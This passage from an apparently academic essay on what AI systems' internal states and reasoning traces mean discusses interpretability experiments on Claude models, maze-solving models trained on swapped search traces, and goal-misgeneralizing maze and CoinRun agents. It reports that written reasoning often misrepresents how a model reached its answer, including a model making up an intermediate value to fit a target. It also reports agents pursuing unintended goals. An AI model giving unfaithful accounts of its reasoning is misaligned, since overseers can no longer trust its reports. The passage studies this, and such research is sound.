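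Chalmers finds this question tricky. Millière and Buckner write that training a model to predict words seems a poor way to give its internal states a function that concerns the world outside the text. They report an argument by Coelho Mollo and Millière that the second stage of training can give states such a function, because it favours states that contribute to factually accurate answers.

Suppose two models end up with exactly the same connections, but developers trained one only to predict text and rewarded the other for accuracy as well. If the argument is right, the same features might be about Texan text in the first model and about Texas in the second. The goal of training would then determine which of the two the features are about, as the history of snapping did for the two groups of toads. This is disputable, since Millière and Buckner also warn against inferring that a model trained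 to predict words does nothing else.

### One state in several tasks

Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic also lets us compare tasks. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes its last digit, 5. Together they give 95. One feature in the second set responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the same feature is active in texts with no plus sign. One case is when the model supplies the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. The feature is also active in a table of astronomical observations, where an observation that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the model predicted 1998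 instead of 1995.

This is like the case of the tiler and the music teacher who both write "12 × 15 = 180". In Egan's terms, the feature has the same mathematical content whether the model is working out a year or a minute. The cognitive content seems to come from other features, such as those that represent when the journal began. Because the inputs also differ between the two cases, we can't attribute the difference in cognitive content to the goal alone.

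An intermediate result can also have a different role from a final answer. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote "9" as the answer by default. Because the text also contains a multiplication, these features activate others that use the 9 to reach 27. The 9 is the sum of 4 and 5 in either role.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) provide a more systematic test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which change in internal activity would make the model more likely to produce that word immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to separate a general readiness to use the word from its role in one sentence. With this method, which they call the *Jacobian lens*, they can list words that an internal state favours even if the model never writes them. They worked mainly with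 Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for some analyses.

In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens showed "spider" at an intermediate stage, although the word isn't in the sentence or the answer. When the researchers swapped the state for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

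The "spider" state may already have contained some trace of the answer "8". To check, the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared when each swap took effect. Swapping the intermediate step worked at an earlier stage of processing, which suggests that the model uses that step before it has computed the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model several tasks about the same thing, such as naming France's capital, main language and continent. In each task, they replaced the state for "France" with the state for "China" in the same way, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. This is close to the test of changing the goal while holding a step fixed. If the state had meant *the country whose capital I need* in the first task and *the country whose language I need* in the second, the same replacement would probably not have worked in both.

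Across 16 tasks involving countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers differently, or the lens may not capture how it represents them. So the evidence for one state with a constant content is good for some concepts and weak for others.

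The goal clearly affected which concepts appeared. The researchers gave the model the same passage after two different questions. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the lens didn't show "adjective" anywhere in the passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three places. The model was sensitive to the grammar in both cases, but only the second question led it to represent the grammatical category in a form the lens could show.

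A goal can also determine whether a state has any effect, as the role claim would lead us to expect. When the model read a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the task was to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

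The Jacobian lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and the states it picks out account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Most of the evidence also comes from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models. *J-Space*, an explainer on the website Hugging Face, sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model, which is much less than an independent replication of the whole study.

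Gurnee and colleagues compare these states with a "global workspace", which some neuroscientists think makes information available throughout the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses what the comparison implies about consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and we can ask what "spider" represents without settling that question.

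### A rhyme chosen in advance

The question sets the model's task in the Dallas example, but when the model writes a rhyming poem, it also chooses a goal of its own. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The rabbit features also promoted features that lead to comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model chose different words in the middle of the line, which led to "habit".

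They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended the next line with that word. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some of the features.

So a represented goal can shape the steps that lead to it. To see whether it also changes their meaning, we can compare lines that start the same way but have different planned endings. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" added, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The plan for "green" changed the line from its first word. In the other two lines, "illuminating" means *lighting up*, even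 though the planned endings differ.

An example from Gurnee and colleagues is more favourable to the selection claim. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. "Face" means "confront" in the original line, but may only mean "look towards" in the altered one. The planned word might therefore select the sense of "face", just as a walker's goal determines what counts as an obstacle.

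This reading of the line is plausible, but readers can get the sense of "face" from the words that follow it. The experiment doesn't show that the model's own state for "face" changed when the plan did. Even if that state did change, both senses already existed in English, so a plan to end with "light" couldn't have made "face" mean *carry*.

### From a feature to a thought

Even if the Texas features are about Texas, they may not amount to a thought. Chalmers distinguishes *concepts* from *propositions* and *attitudes*. *Texas* is a concept, which isn't true or false, while *Dallas is in Texas* is a true proposition. An attitude is what a system does with a proposition, such as believing it, supposing it or having it as a goal. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

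The Dallas experiment mostly reveals which concepts are active. Features for "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital" could all be active in a system that represents Dallas as in Texas, or in one that wrongly represents it as the capital of Texas. The answer "Austin" is evidence against the second possibility, but we can't rule it out by listing the active features.

This makes it harder to compare contents by asking which facts would make them false. When the researchers swap in California, the model may now falsely represent Dallas as being in California, or the concept *California* may just be active at a point where the model needs the name of a state, without any claim about Dallas.

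Chalmers describes some progress towards finding propositions. Feng and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict something from a network's activity. One probe identified people's names, another countries, and a third detected which name went with which country. Together the probes could recover a proposition such as *Greg lives in Italy*.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe another example, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes of the model's activity identified whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activity for a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

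Unlike *Texas*, *this square is black* can be true or false, so it is closer to a thought. The model learned to predict legal moves, but a player trying to win would need the same fact about the square. A state that misrepresented the square's color would be wrong for either purpose.

Attitudes are harder to detect. The rabbit features might be a prediction that the line will end with "rabbit", or a goal to end it that way. The same ending would fit both, so they differ in force. Lindsey and colleagues argue that the model isn't merely predicting its own output, because it has several candidate endings active and writes a different line when the researchers suppress its preferred one.

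Chalmers mentions a principle that also favours calling this a goal. Roughly, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring it about, provided its beliefs are true. The model's choice of "like a" fits this principle because those words lead naturally to "rabbit". But we can apply the principle only if we already assume what the rabbit features represent.

These features may represent more than the word "rabbit". In one of the poems where the researchers added them, the line ended "like a timid hare", which suggests that they represent the animal as well as the word. But the feature for "green" is active even when the word is misspelt. Such cases make it hard to say whether the model's plan is about words or what they stand for.

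Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, which would list an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. In his sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning and judges, with 0.8 confidence, that a certain queen move will win. It then adopts the goal of making that move. If the program wanted to lose, it could make the same judgement and avoid the move, as Anscombe's farmer might avoid Hereford. But the log records attitudes and propositions separately by design, so it can't show that a real system separates them.

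Current methods can't produce such a log. Chalmers thinks the features that researchers find are better evidence of concepts than of propositions, and he doubts that all of them are concepts. For example, a feature that is active when a model flatters someone might indicate flattery without representing it.

A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but Chalmers warns that it often misrepresents how the model reached its answer. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from a target answer and making up an intermediate value to fit. That value would still be correct only if it matched the result of the calculation it was supposed to report, however well it led to the target.

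## Language models trained on traces that belong to another problem

A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes a trace, sometimes many pages long, before it answers. Developers often train language models by rewarding written steps that lead to the right answer, whether or not the steps are correct. In *Position*, a paper against treating traces as thoughts, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) explain this training using the model DeepSeek-R1 as an example.

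1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check.
2. Have the model write several traces, each ending in an answer.
3. Check the answers and ignore what is in the traces.
4. Adjust the model's connections so that it becomes more likely to write the sequences that ended in a right answer, and less likely to write the others.

When training rewards only the final answer, the reward strengthens or weakens the whole sequence, including the trace. A model that simplified 16/64 by crossing out the sixes would get the same reward as one that divided both numbers by 16. Training therefore favors traces for their effect on the answer, much as natural selection favored snapping at worms because it fed toads. Some developers use other methods, such as paying people to check each step.

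If serving a goal were enough to give a step its content, two traces that served the goal equally well would both be about the problem being solved. Researchers have come close to testing this idea by training models on traces copied from other problems.

### Search traces for mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included traces from A*, a standard search algorithm.

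1. Put the starting cell on a list of cells to explore, called the *open list*.
2. Pick the cell on the list with the lowest sum of two numbers: the steps taken to reach it from the start, and the distance from it to the goal if there were no walls.
3. If this cell is the goal, stop and read off the path. Otherwise, move the cell to a *closed list* and put its free neighbours on the open list.
4. Go back to the second step.

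A* prints a line whenever it adds a cell to either list. Suppose the start is at (2, 3) and the goal is at (5, 3). The line "create 3 3 c1 c2" records that A* has put cell (3, 3) on the open list, that the cell is one step from the start, and that the goal is at least two more steps away. In another maze, the same line would be false if (3, 3) were a wall or the start were somewhere else. So these lines pass the rough check for content, since particular facts about a maze would make them false.

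The models had about 380 million parameters, which started at random values, and a vocabulary of 944 symbols. They never learned a human language. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, the A* trace for it and the correct path. After training, a model that was given a new maze wrote its own trace and then a path.

Because A* follows exact rules, the researchers could write a program to check the models' traces. Nobody has a comparable checker for pages of ordinary English. The program replays a trace line by line and keeps its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if, for example, a line enters a wall or closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or if the trace leads to a different path from the one the model gives.

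One model, trained on mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, solved 79.9% of new mazes of that kind, with valid traces in 97.7% of those cases. A model trained on more open, cave-like mazes solved 56.2% of new ones, with valid traces in 81.1% of those cases. In a separate experiment with a smaller training set, the researchers tested a model on mazes that needed longer searches than any it had seen. It solved 16.2% of the hardest group, and only about half of those solutions followed a valid trace.

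Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a valid trace isn't a reliable sign of a correct solution, nor a correct solution a reliable sign of a valid trace. This is right, but their standard for validity is strict. One bad line invalidates a trace of a thousand symbols or more, even though the model may still have relied on all the other lines. The researchers had to change the traces used in training to find out whether the models need traces about the right maze.

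### Swapping the traces

The researchers made a second set of training examples by shuffling the traces. Each maze kept its correct path but came with the A* trace for an unrelated maze, which had a different start, goal and walls. They also trained a model on mazes and paths with no traces. The table gives the percentage of new mazes that each model solved. The first three kinds of maze have no loops, while the last two are cave-like and can have loops.

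| Training examples | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style mazes, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style mazes, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

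Models trained on swapped traces were far more accurate than models trained without traces, and at least about as accurate as models trained on correct ones. The largest gain over correct traces was for models trained on Searchformer-style mazes and tested on Drunkard's Walk mazes, where accuracy was 62.1% with correct traces and 95.4% with swapped ones. When the researchers repeated this comparison with different random initial weights, the gap narrowed to 66.3% with correct traces and 87.8% with swapped ones. None of the traces written by the models trained on swapped traces was valid for the maze being solved.

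The researchers then gave the models further training that rewarded only correct paths. The Wilson model with swapped traces improved from 83.3% to 99.5% on Wilson mazes, but all its traces were still invalid. The Searchformer-style model with correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own kind of maze, but the share of its solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Trace validity rose very slightly in the Wilson model with correct traces. So rewarding the answer can preserve the connection between trace and maze, weaken it, or fail to create one.

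One result suggests that models trained on correct traces do use them. As Valmeekam and colleagues swapped a larger share of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share approached 100%. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness. But if a model never used the relation between a trace and its maze, breaking that relation in some examples would presumably do no harm. Perhaps models learn to rely on traces that always match the maze, learn to ignore traces that never do, and perform worst when the two kinds are mixed and they can't distinguish them.

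### What a swapped trace could mean

Someone who explains content by goals or functions could say three things about a swapped trace:

- It has no content, because its benefit doesn't depend on any.
- Its content is whatever explains the benefit.
- It keeps the content it had when the search program wrote it.

The view that a swapped trace has no content follows fairly directly from Shea's theory, on which a state's content is the correlation or correspondence that explains the system's success. A swapped trace corresponds to the maze it came from, but this doesn't explain how the model solves a different one. The accuracies support this, but they don't show that correct traces lack content too. A model trained on correct traces may rely on their correspondence to the maze, even if a model trained on swapped traces succeeds another way.

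If a trace's content is whatever explains its benefit, we need to know what explains the benefit. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) distinguishes two possible explanations. Traces may help because they record useful facts and intermediate values, or because each extra symbol gives the model more computation before it has to answer. A 2024 experiment by Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman supports the second explanation for some tasks. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that they found strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, add that the model couldn't do the task when it had neither the dots nor a trace, so the dots did help.

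However, giving the model extra computation doesn't give the dots content, since no fact about a maze would make a row of dots false. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares traces to words that people mumble to jog their memory, when it hardly matters what the words are. If the benefit of mumbling counted as its content, coffee would also have content when it helps someone think. The model's internal activity while it writes the dots might well represent something about the problem, but then that activity has the content, not the dots.

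Swapped traces could also help by teaching a model about grids in general. Any A* trace shows that neighbouring cells differ by one in one coordinate, which is useful to a model trained from scratch. If this explains the benefit, a swapped trace may have content about grids, but still not about the maze the model is solving. Training on traces of meaningless symbols would help separate this explanation from the one about extra computation.

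For the training examples, the most natural view is that each trace keeps its original content. A tiler's notes on a kitchen are still about the kitchen if someone files them under "bathroom". Similarly, A* produced each trace while searching a particular maze, and the trace remains an accurate record of that search after the researchers attach it to another maze.

This view is harder to apply to traces that a trained model generates. No search produced them, so there is no original maze for them to be about. The symbols might keep a general meaning from the A* format, in which "create" means *put on the open list*, but nothing seems to determine which maze a cell belongs to.

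The checker evaluates such a trace as a claim about the maze the model was given. In tests of the swapped Wilson model across all five kinds of maze, the first error was usually closing a cell that wasn't on the open list (59%) or entering a wall (31%). It seems better to say that these traces serve the goal of solving the maze without being about the maze. A defender of the strong claim could accept the checker's reading and say that the goal makes the trace about the maze. But then the model would regularly find correct paths after giving a false account of its search, and the trace's content would explain neither the model's successes nor its failures.

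The traces could still carry information about the maze in a form the checker doesn't recognise. One could test this by taking a model trained on swapped traces and replacing the trace it writes for one maze with the trace it writes for another. If the model still found the right path through the first maze, the written trace couldn't be supplying that information.

### Written steps with little effect

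Larger models that write in English also produce many steps that hardly affect their answers. Quanta Magazine reports that between 30% and 60% of the steps some open models wrote had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to maths problems. The finding comes from *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* by Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), who later extended the study to newer models.

1. Stop the trace just after the step and ask for the final result. Record how much probability the model gives to the answer it reached with its full trace.
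2. Slightly change the numbers in the step and measure again. Call the difference *a*.
3. Slightly change the numbers in all the earlier steps, then repeat the comparison with and without the change to this step. Call the difference *b*.
4. Take the average size of the two differences, ½(|*a*| + |*b*|).

The researchers call a step *decorative* if this score is close to zero. On a standard set of maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, so changing the step shifted the probability by half a percentage point or less on average. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps, the model kept most of its accuracy.

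This method probably misses some useful steps. The model has to answer immediately, so a step that only prepares for later ones can get a low score. For example, "Let *r* be the number of rows" does little to help a tiler who has to give the total immediately. Zhao and colleagues accept that their measure is approximate and doesn't capture every causal pathway.

Even a step with no effect can have content. In one of their examples, a model writes a correct check of its work. After the researchers alter the numbers in the earlier steps, the model ignores the check and gives a wrong answer. The check can be correct only if it has content, and that content doesn't come from its effect on this answer. Someone who thinks function determines content can reply that such sentences had useful effects during training, just as the toad's prey signal keeps its content when the toad misses. But that reply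 relies on the history of training, not just the goal of the present process.

The researchers could also change whether a model used a step without changing the step's wording. They took the difference between the model's internal activity during influential steps and during decorative ones, and added it to the activity during a check the model had ignored. At best, this corrected about 51% of the wrong answers. The simplest description is that the model started using the same check it had ignored, which fits the role claim.

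### Changing a step to change the answer

Replacing a step with one that implies a particular different answer can show whether the answer depends on the step's content. This is a better test than damaging the step, because a worse answer after damage isn't enough to show that dependence. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) ran the replacement test on two small pretrained language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*

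The models received lists of facts about made-up names, so they couldn't answer from memory. Suppose that in one list, Ann's teacher is Bob, Bob's neighbour is Cat and Dan's neighbour is Eve. Asked who the neighbour of Ann's teacher is, the model writes "Bob" as its first step and then answers "Cat". If someone changes that first step to "Dan", a model that uses the step should answer "Eve". The real problems had two to six steps.

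Qwen3-4B gave the predicted new answer in 88.2% of 873 such edits. The researchers also left the written name alone and changed only the model's internal activity. In the example, the text still read "Bob", but they replaced the model's activity at that point with its activity from a run in which it had written "Dan". The answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activity in an unrelated place. Changing the original fact in the list succeeded in only 83% of cases, so 76.9% is close to the most one could expect.

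Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane think that editing the text makes the model's original reasoning seem to depend on the step more than it did, because the model may reread the altered text. That matters if we want to know how the model reached its first answer, but not if we want to know whether the content of written steps can guide an answer, since rereading is one way it could.

These results are very different from those for swapped traces. When "Bob" becomes "Dan", the answer changes as we would expect from the meaning of the step. The smaller model was less consistent. With the change to internal activity, it gave the predicted answer 68.4% of the time on two-step problems but 29.7% of the time on six-step problems. The tasks were artificial, and the prompt told the models to write out every step. Since the names were made up, the experiment shows only that a step can pick out the right entry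 in a list, not that it can refer to a person or a city.

The experiment also changes the step while keeping the goal fixed. A direct test of whether goals fix content would keep the written step "Bob" and change the question, perhaps by asking about the teacher's employer instead of the teacher's neighbour. If the role claim is right, the model should then use "Bob" to look up a different fact about the same person.

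Other experiments suggest that the steps within one trace differ greatly in how much they affect accuracy. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced steps with text from another problem's trace. Replacing steps that an earlier test had suggested were dispensable lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while replacing neighbouring steps lowered it by 2 points. In a set of logic problems whose steps depend closely on one another, replacing even the seemingly dispensable steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

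### Models that learned language first

The maze models give only limited evidence about reasoning models in general use. A model that starts with random weights has never used the word "create" before, so training can turn it into a placeholder. A model already trained on a great deal of English treats "Bob" and "Dan" differently, and rewarding its answers may leave much of that difference intact. The words in its traces could then get their content from earlier use, as the words in the proof about √2 do.

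Valmeekam and colleagues partly tested this reply by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in simple English. The model solved 99.3% of depth-first mazes when trained with correct traces, 78.2% with no traces, and 76.6% with swapped traces. They say their findings carry over, because training on swapped traces greatly improved the original model, which solved almost none of these mazes. But training without traces improved it just as much. Swapped traces gave lower scores than no traces on four of the five kinds of maze, sometimes slightly and sometimes considerably, and raised the score on the fifth only from 0.2% to 0.7%.

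The most surprising result, that an irrelevant trace is much better than none, did not recur in the larger model. Correct traces were clearly better than swapped ones on three kinds of maze and slightly better on the other two. This is still weak evidence about language models in general, because it comes from one model, whose earlier training may have included mazes.

Other results are less favourable to the reply. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which their group fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on question answering. The models trained on incorrect steps with correct answers did better than those trained on correct steps. Even for models that have already learned a language, then, correct steps evidently aren't always the most useful ones to train on.

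The type of problem may matter as much as the type of model. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) repeats the swapping experiment with grade-school maths. As the number of operations grows, the accuracy of the model trained on swapped traces drops sharply compared with that of models trained on correct ones. The paper suggests that harder maths problems need more operations in sequence, while the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout within a grid of the same size. The model can use a result it has written as input for the next operation, but a dot or an irrelevant line contains no result to use. This would also explain why steps mattered so much in the lookup and logic problems.

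None of these studies covers the most capable models, whose developers don't publish their full traces. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed, including critics, accept that findings about small open models may not apply to more capable ones.

### Whether to call traces reasoning

Kambhampati and colleagues want people to stop calling traces "thoughts" or "reasoning". They argue that traces look like human reasoning because the models learned from human writing, so the resemblance may be accidental. They also worry about misplaced trust. In a study by their group, people who saw a trace or a summary of it were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer. A reader's sense that a trace is making progress is an unreliable guide, as it was for James's readers of well-formed nonsense.

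Their position is more moderate than their paper's title suggests. They accept that people could interpret some passages in a trace as reasoning, but object to relying on this. They also make an exception for instructions that a model sends to other programs, which have to mean something outside the model. But some of their arguments go too far. They say that a model that writes "aha" can't have had anything like a sudden change of mind, because it has no internal state of that kind and the only difference is one more word in its input. That is hard to reconcile with experiments in which changing an internal state, such as the one for "spider", changes the answer.

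They also deny that a longer trace means more thinking. In the maze experiments, the Wilson model solved only 5 of 100 grids without walls, and often filled all its available space with needless search. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) gives contrary evidence. In both people and reasoning models, carrying digits makes a sum take more effort, by an amount that depends on how the sum is presented, and larger models match people more closely. This is hard to explain if traces are only padding. But the length of a trace could follow the difficulty of a sum even if the sentences in the trace were wrong.

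Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, objects to the word "reasoning" on different grounds. Training rewards a language model for matching patterns in data, not for obeying logic, so Højer prefers to call what it does "inference", in the statistical sense. This standard seems too high, because people's reasoning isn't guaranteed to be logically consistent either, as the problem about the king and the ten showed. We also can't tell from a description of how a model gets from one word to the next whether the whole process follows an argument, just as we can't tell this about the General Problem Solver from a description of the currents in the computer running it.

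Kempt and Lavie defend using the word "reasoning" for what these models do. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that it can be purely a matter of behaviour. Children learn to reason partly by imitation, and adults use rules of thumb that they don't fully understand. Reasoning models likewise imitate people who think aloud, and can build on what they have written and correct it. Kempt and Lavie call this "simulated reasoning" and count it as real reasoning. However, they deny that the models understand what they write, and they expect the models to make mistakes that common sense would prevent.

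The swapped maze models are a difficult case for this view. They solve new problems, so they seem to meet the definition. But Kempt and Lavie's main evidence is that models learn from their own text, and a model can learn little from a search through some other maze. Qwen3-4B fits their view better, because changing its written steps usually changed its answers to match. If Kempt and Lavie count both as reasoning, they have to accept that a process can be reasoning even when its written steps aren't about the problem it solves.

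## An agent that learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese

The maze models in the last section wrote traces, so researchers could compare each written step with the maze. A system that only moves writes no trace, and its intermediate steps are states of its network. Developers often train such a system, called an *agent*, by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for certain outcomes, much as training rewards a reasoning model for right answers.

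In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in this way to play simple video games. In one game, a mouse has to get through a maze to a piece of cheese. The agent sees a picture of the maze, chooses a direction, and gets a reward if the mouse reaches the cheese. It practised for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different mazes, all with the cheese in the top right-hand corner.

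The researchers then put the cheese in random places. The mouse could still find its way through new mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward. If the mouse had got stuck or wandered about, it would have failed by losing its abilities instead.

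Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at random spots within a region around the corner. As they enlarged the region, the agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The agents' behaviour was easier to correct in another game, CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained that way usually ran past a coin placed elsewhere, but they did much better if the coin had been in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent follow the coin anywhere.

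### What guides the mouse

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these maze agents more closely. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block at the top right. They tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes where the mouse reaches a fork, with one path leading to the cheese and the other to the corner.

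The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it did not simply ignore the cheese. The researchers could predict where it would go with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including the distance between the fork and the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they allowed for the length of the path.

About halfway through, the network has turned the picture of the maze into 128 grids of numbers, called *channels*. The researchers looked through them and found 11 in which the high numbers moved when the cheese was moved. They checked this in two ways.

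1. They replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity from a different maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%.
2. They left the cheese alone and raised a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. The mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze.

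The second method didn't work for every location, and moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect. Other parts of the network therefore probably respond to cheese too.

The researchers also found a change in the network's activity that made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, and another that made it less likely to go for the cheese. When they applied both at once, they got both effects. So the network's response to the cheese seems partly separate from its attraction to the corner.

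This suggests that the 11 channels mean "the cheese is here". The mouse goes for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, so if the channels meant "the place to go", they would be wrong whenever they marked the cheese and the mouse went to the corner. As markers of the cheese, they can be right in both cases, with the network making less use of them in some mazes. That fits the role claim, though the test isn't perfect, because the mazes differ as well as the goals.

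### "Cheese there" or "corner there"

This agent had to learn something about cheese, because the cheese could be on any free square in its block. The harder case is an agent whose cheese was always exactly in the corner. Suppose it has an inner state that marks one place in the maze and steers the mouse towards it. In training, the cheese and the corner were always both at that place, so every successful trip earned the same reward whether we describe it as reaching the cheese or reaching the corner. The state's meaning then depends on which goal we choose.

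*The reward* seems to support reading the state as "cheese there". The game gives the reward when the mouse reaches the cheese, and the corner helps only because the cheese is in it. Ruth Millikan's theory of the toad would imply roughly the same reading. But on Karen Neander's theory, the meaning depends on what the network was sensitive to. If it responded to the outer walls and would have done so without any cheese, the state meant "corner there". The two theories also disagree about the toad, but here researchers can at least read the reward rule in the game's code.

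*The designers' intention* is not entirely clear. Langosco and colleagues call reaching the cheese the "intended objective", but they set up the training to show that an agent could learn something else, so in a sense they hoped the mouse would go to the corner.

In another of their experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which reproduced this result in smaller mazes, points out that the agent has misgeneralized if its designer wanted lines, but has done well if the designer wanted yellow things. Two designers with these different wishes could share one training run and get the same network. A defender of the selection claim could say that the same state means "line there" for one designer and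 "yellow thing there" for the other, but this wouldn't help us predict anything, since the agent behaves the same way for both.

*The user's instruction* can't fix what the mouse's intermediate steps mean, because the agent doesn't take instructions. One person might use it to find cheese and another to reach exits that are always at the top right, but neither purpose enters the network. A language model does receive the user's instruction as part of its input, so a new instruction changes the mechanism's starting point as well as its goal.

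*The objective that the agent learned* seems to be to reach the corner, which favours "corner there". But an agent may have learned more than one objective. In the CoinRun agent, a *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and an *actor* chooses the moves and learns from the critic's estimates. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was at the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor moved the character through it and onwards in all 114 trials. The critic seems to have learned to value the wall, and the actor to move right.

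| Source of the goal | What the state meant in training | If the mouse heads for a corner with no cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | "Cheese there", on Millikan's theory | The state is false |
| Designer's intention | Whatever the designer wanted the agent to find | It depends on the designer |
| User's purpose | Whatever the user wanted to reach | It depends on the user |
| Learned objective | "Corner there" | The state is true |

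These answers differ even though the network is the same in every row. At most, this supports the selection claim, because both contents were available in the training mazes. A designer who wanted the mouse to find the longest path couldn't have made the state mean "longest path there", because nothing in the network or its training was connected to the longest path.

### Which purposes count for an artificial system

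In *Making AI Intelligible*, a book on what the outputs of AI systems mean, Cappelen and Dever (2021) list three places to look for such a system's purpose. It could come from the designers' intentions or from whatever corresponds to survival for an artificial system, or it could belong to the combination of the system and the people who use it. They leave the choice open but suggest asking which purpose would let the people interpreting the system gain the most knowledge.

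The second option gives an odd result for the mouse. Mini and colleagues say they chose their network because it misgeneralizes, so its visits to the corner have done more to keep it in use than its visits to the cheese. But this seems unlikely to have changed what its inner states mean.

One of Cappelen and Dever's examples bears more directly on whether goals fix content. A programmer trains a system to tell a bank whether a loan is safe, and at first corrects it whenever it is wrong about whether a borrower will default. Later the programmer tells it how much money each decision cost the bank. The system then makes more mistakes about defaults but saves the bank money. Cappelen and Dever suggest that its "yes" may have changed meaning, from "safe from default" to "safe from costly default", in which case it isn't really making more mistakes.

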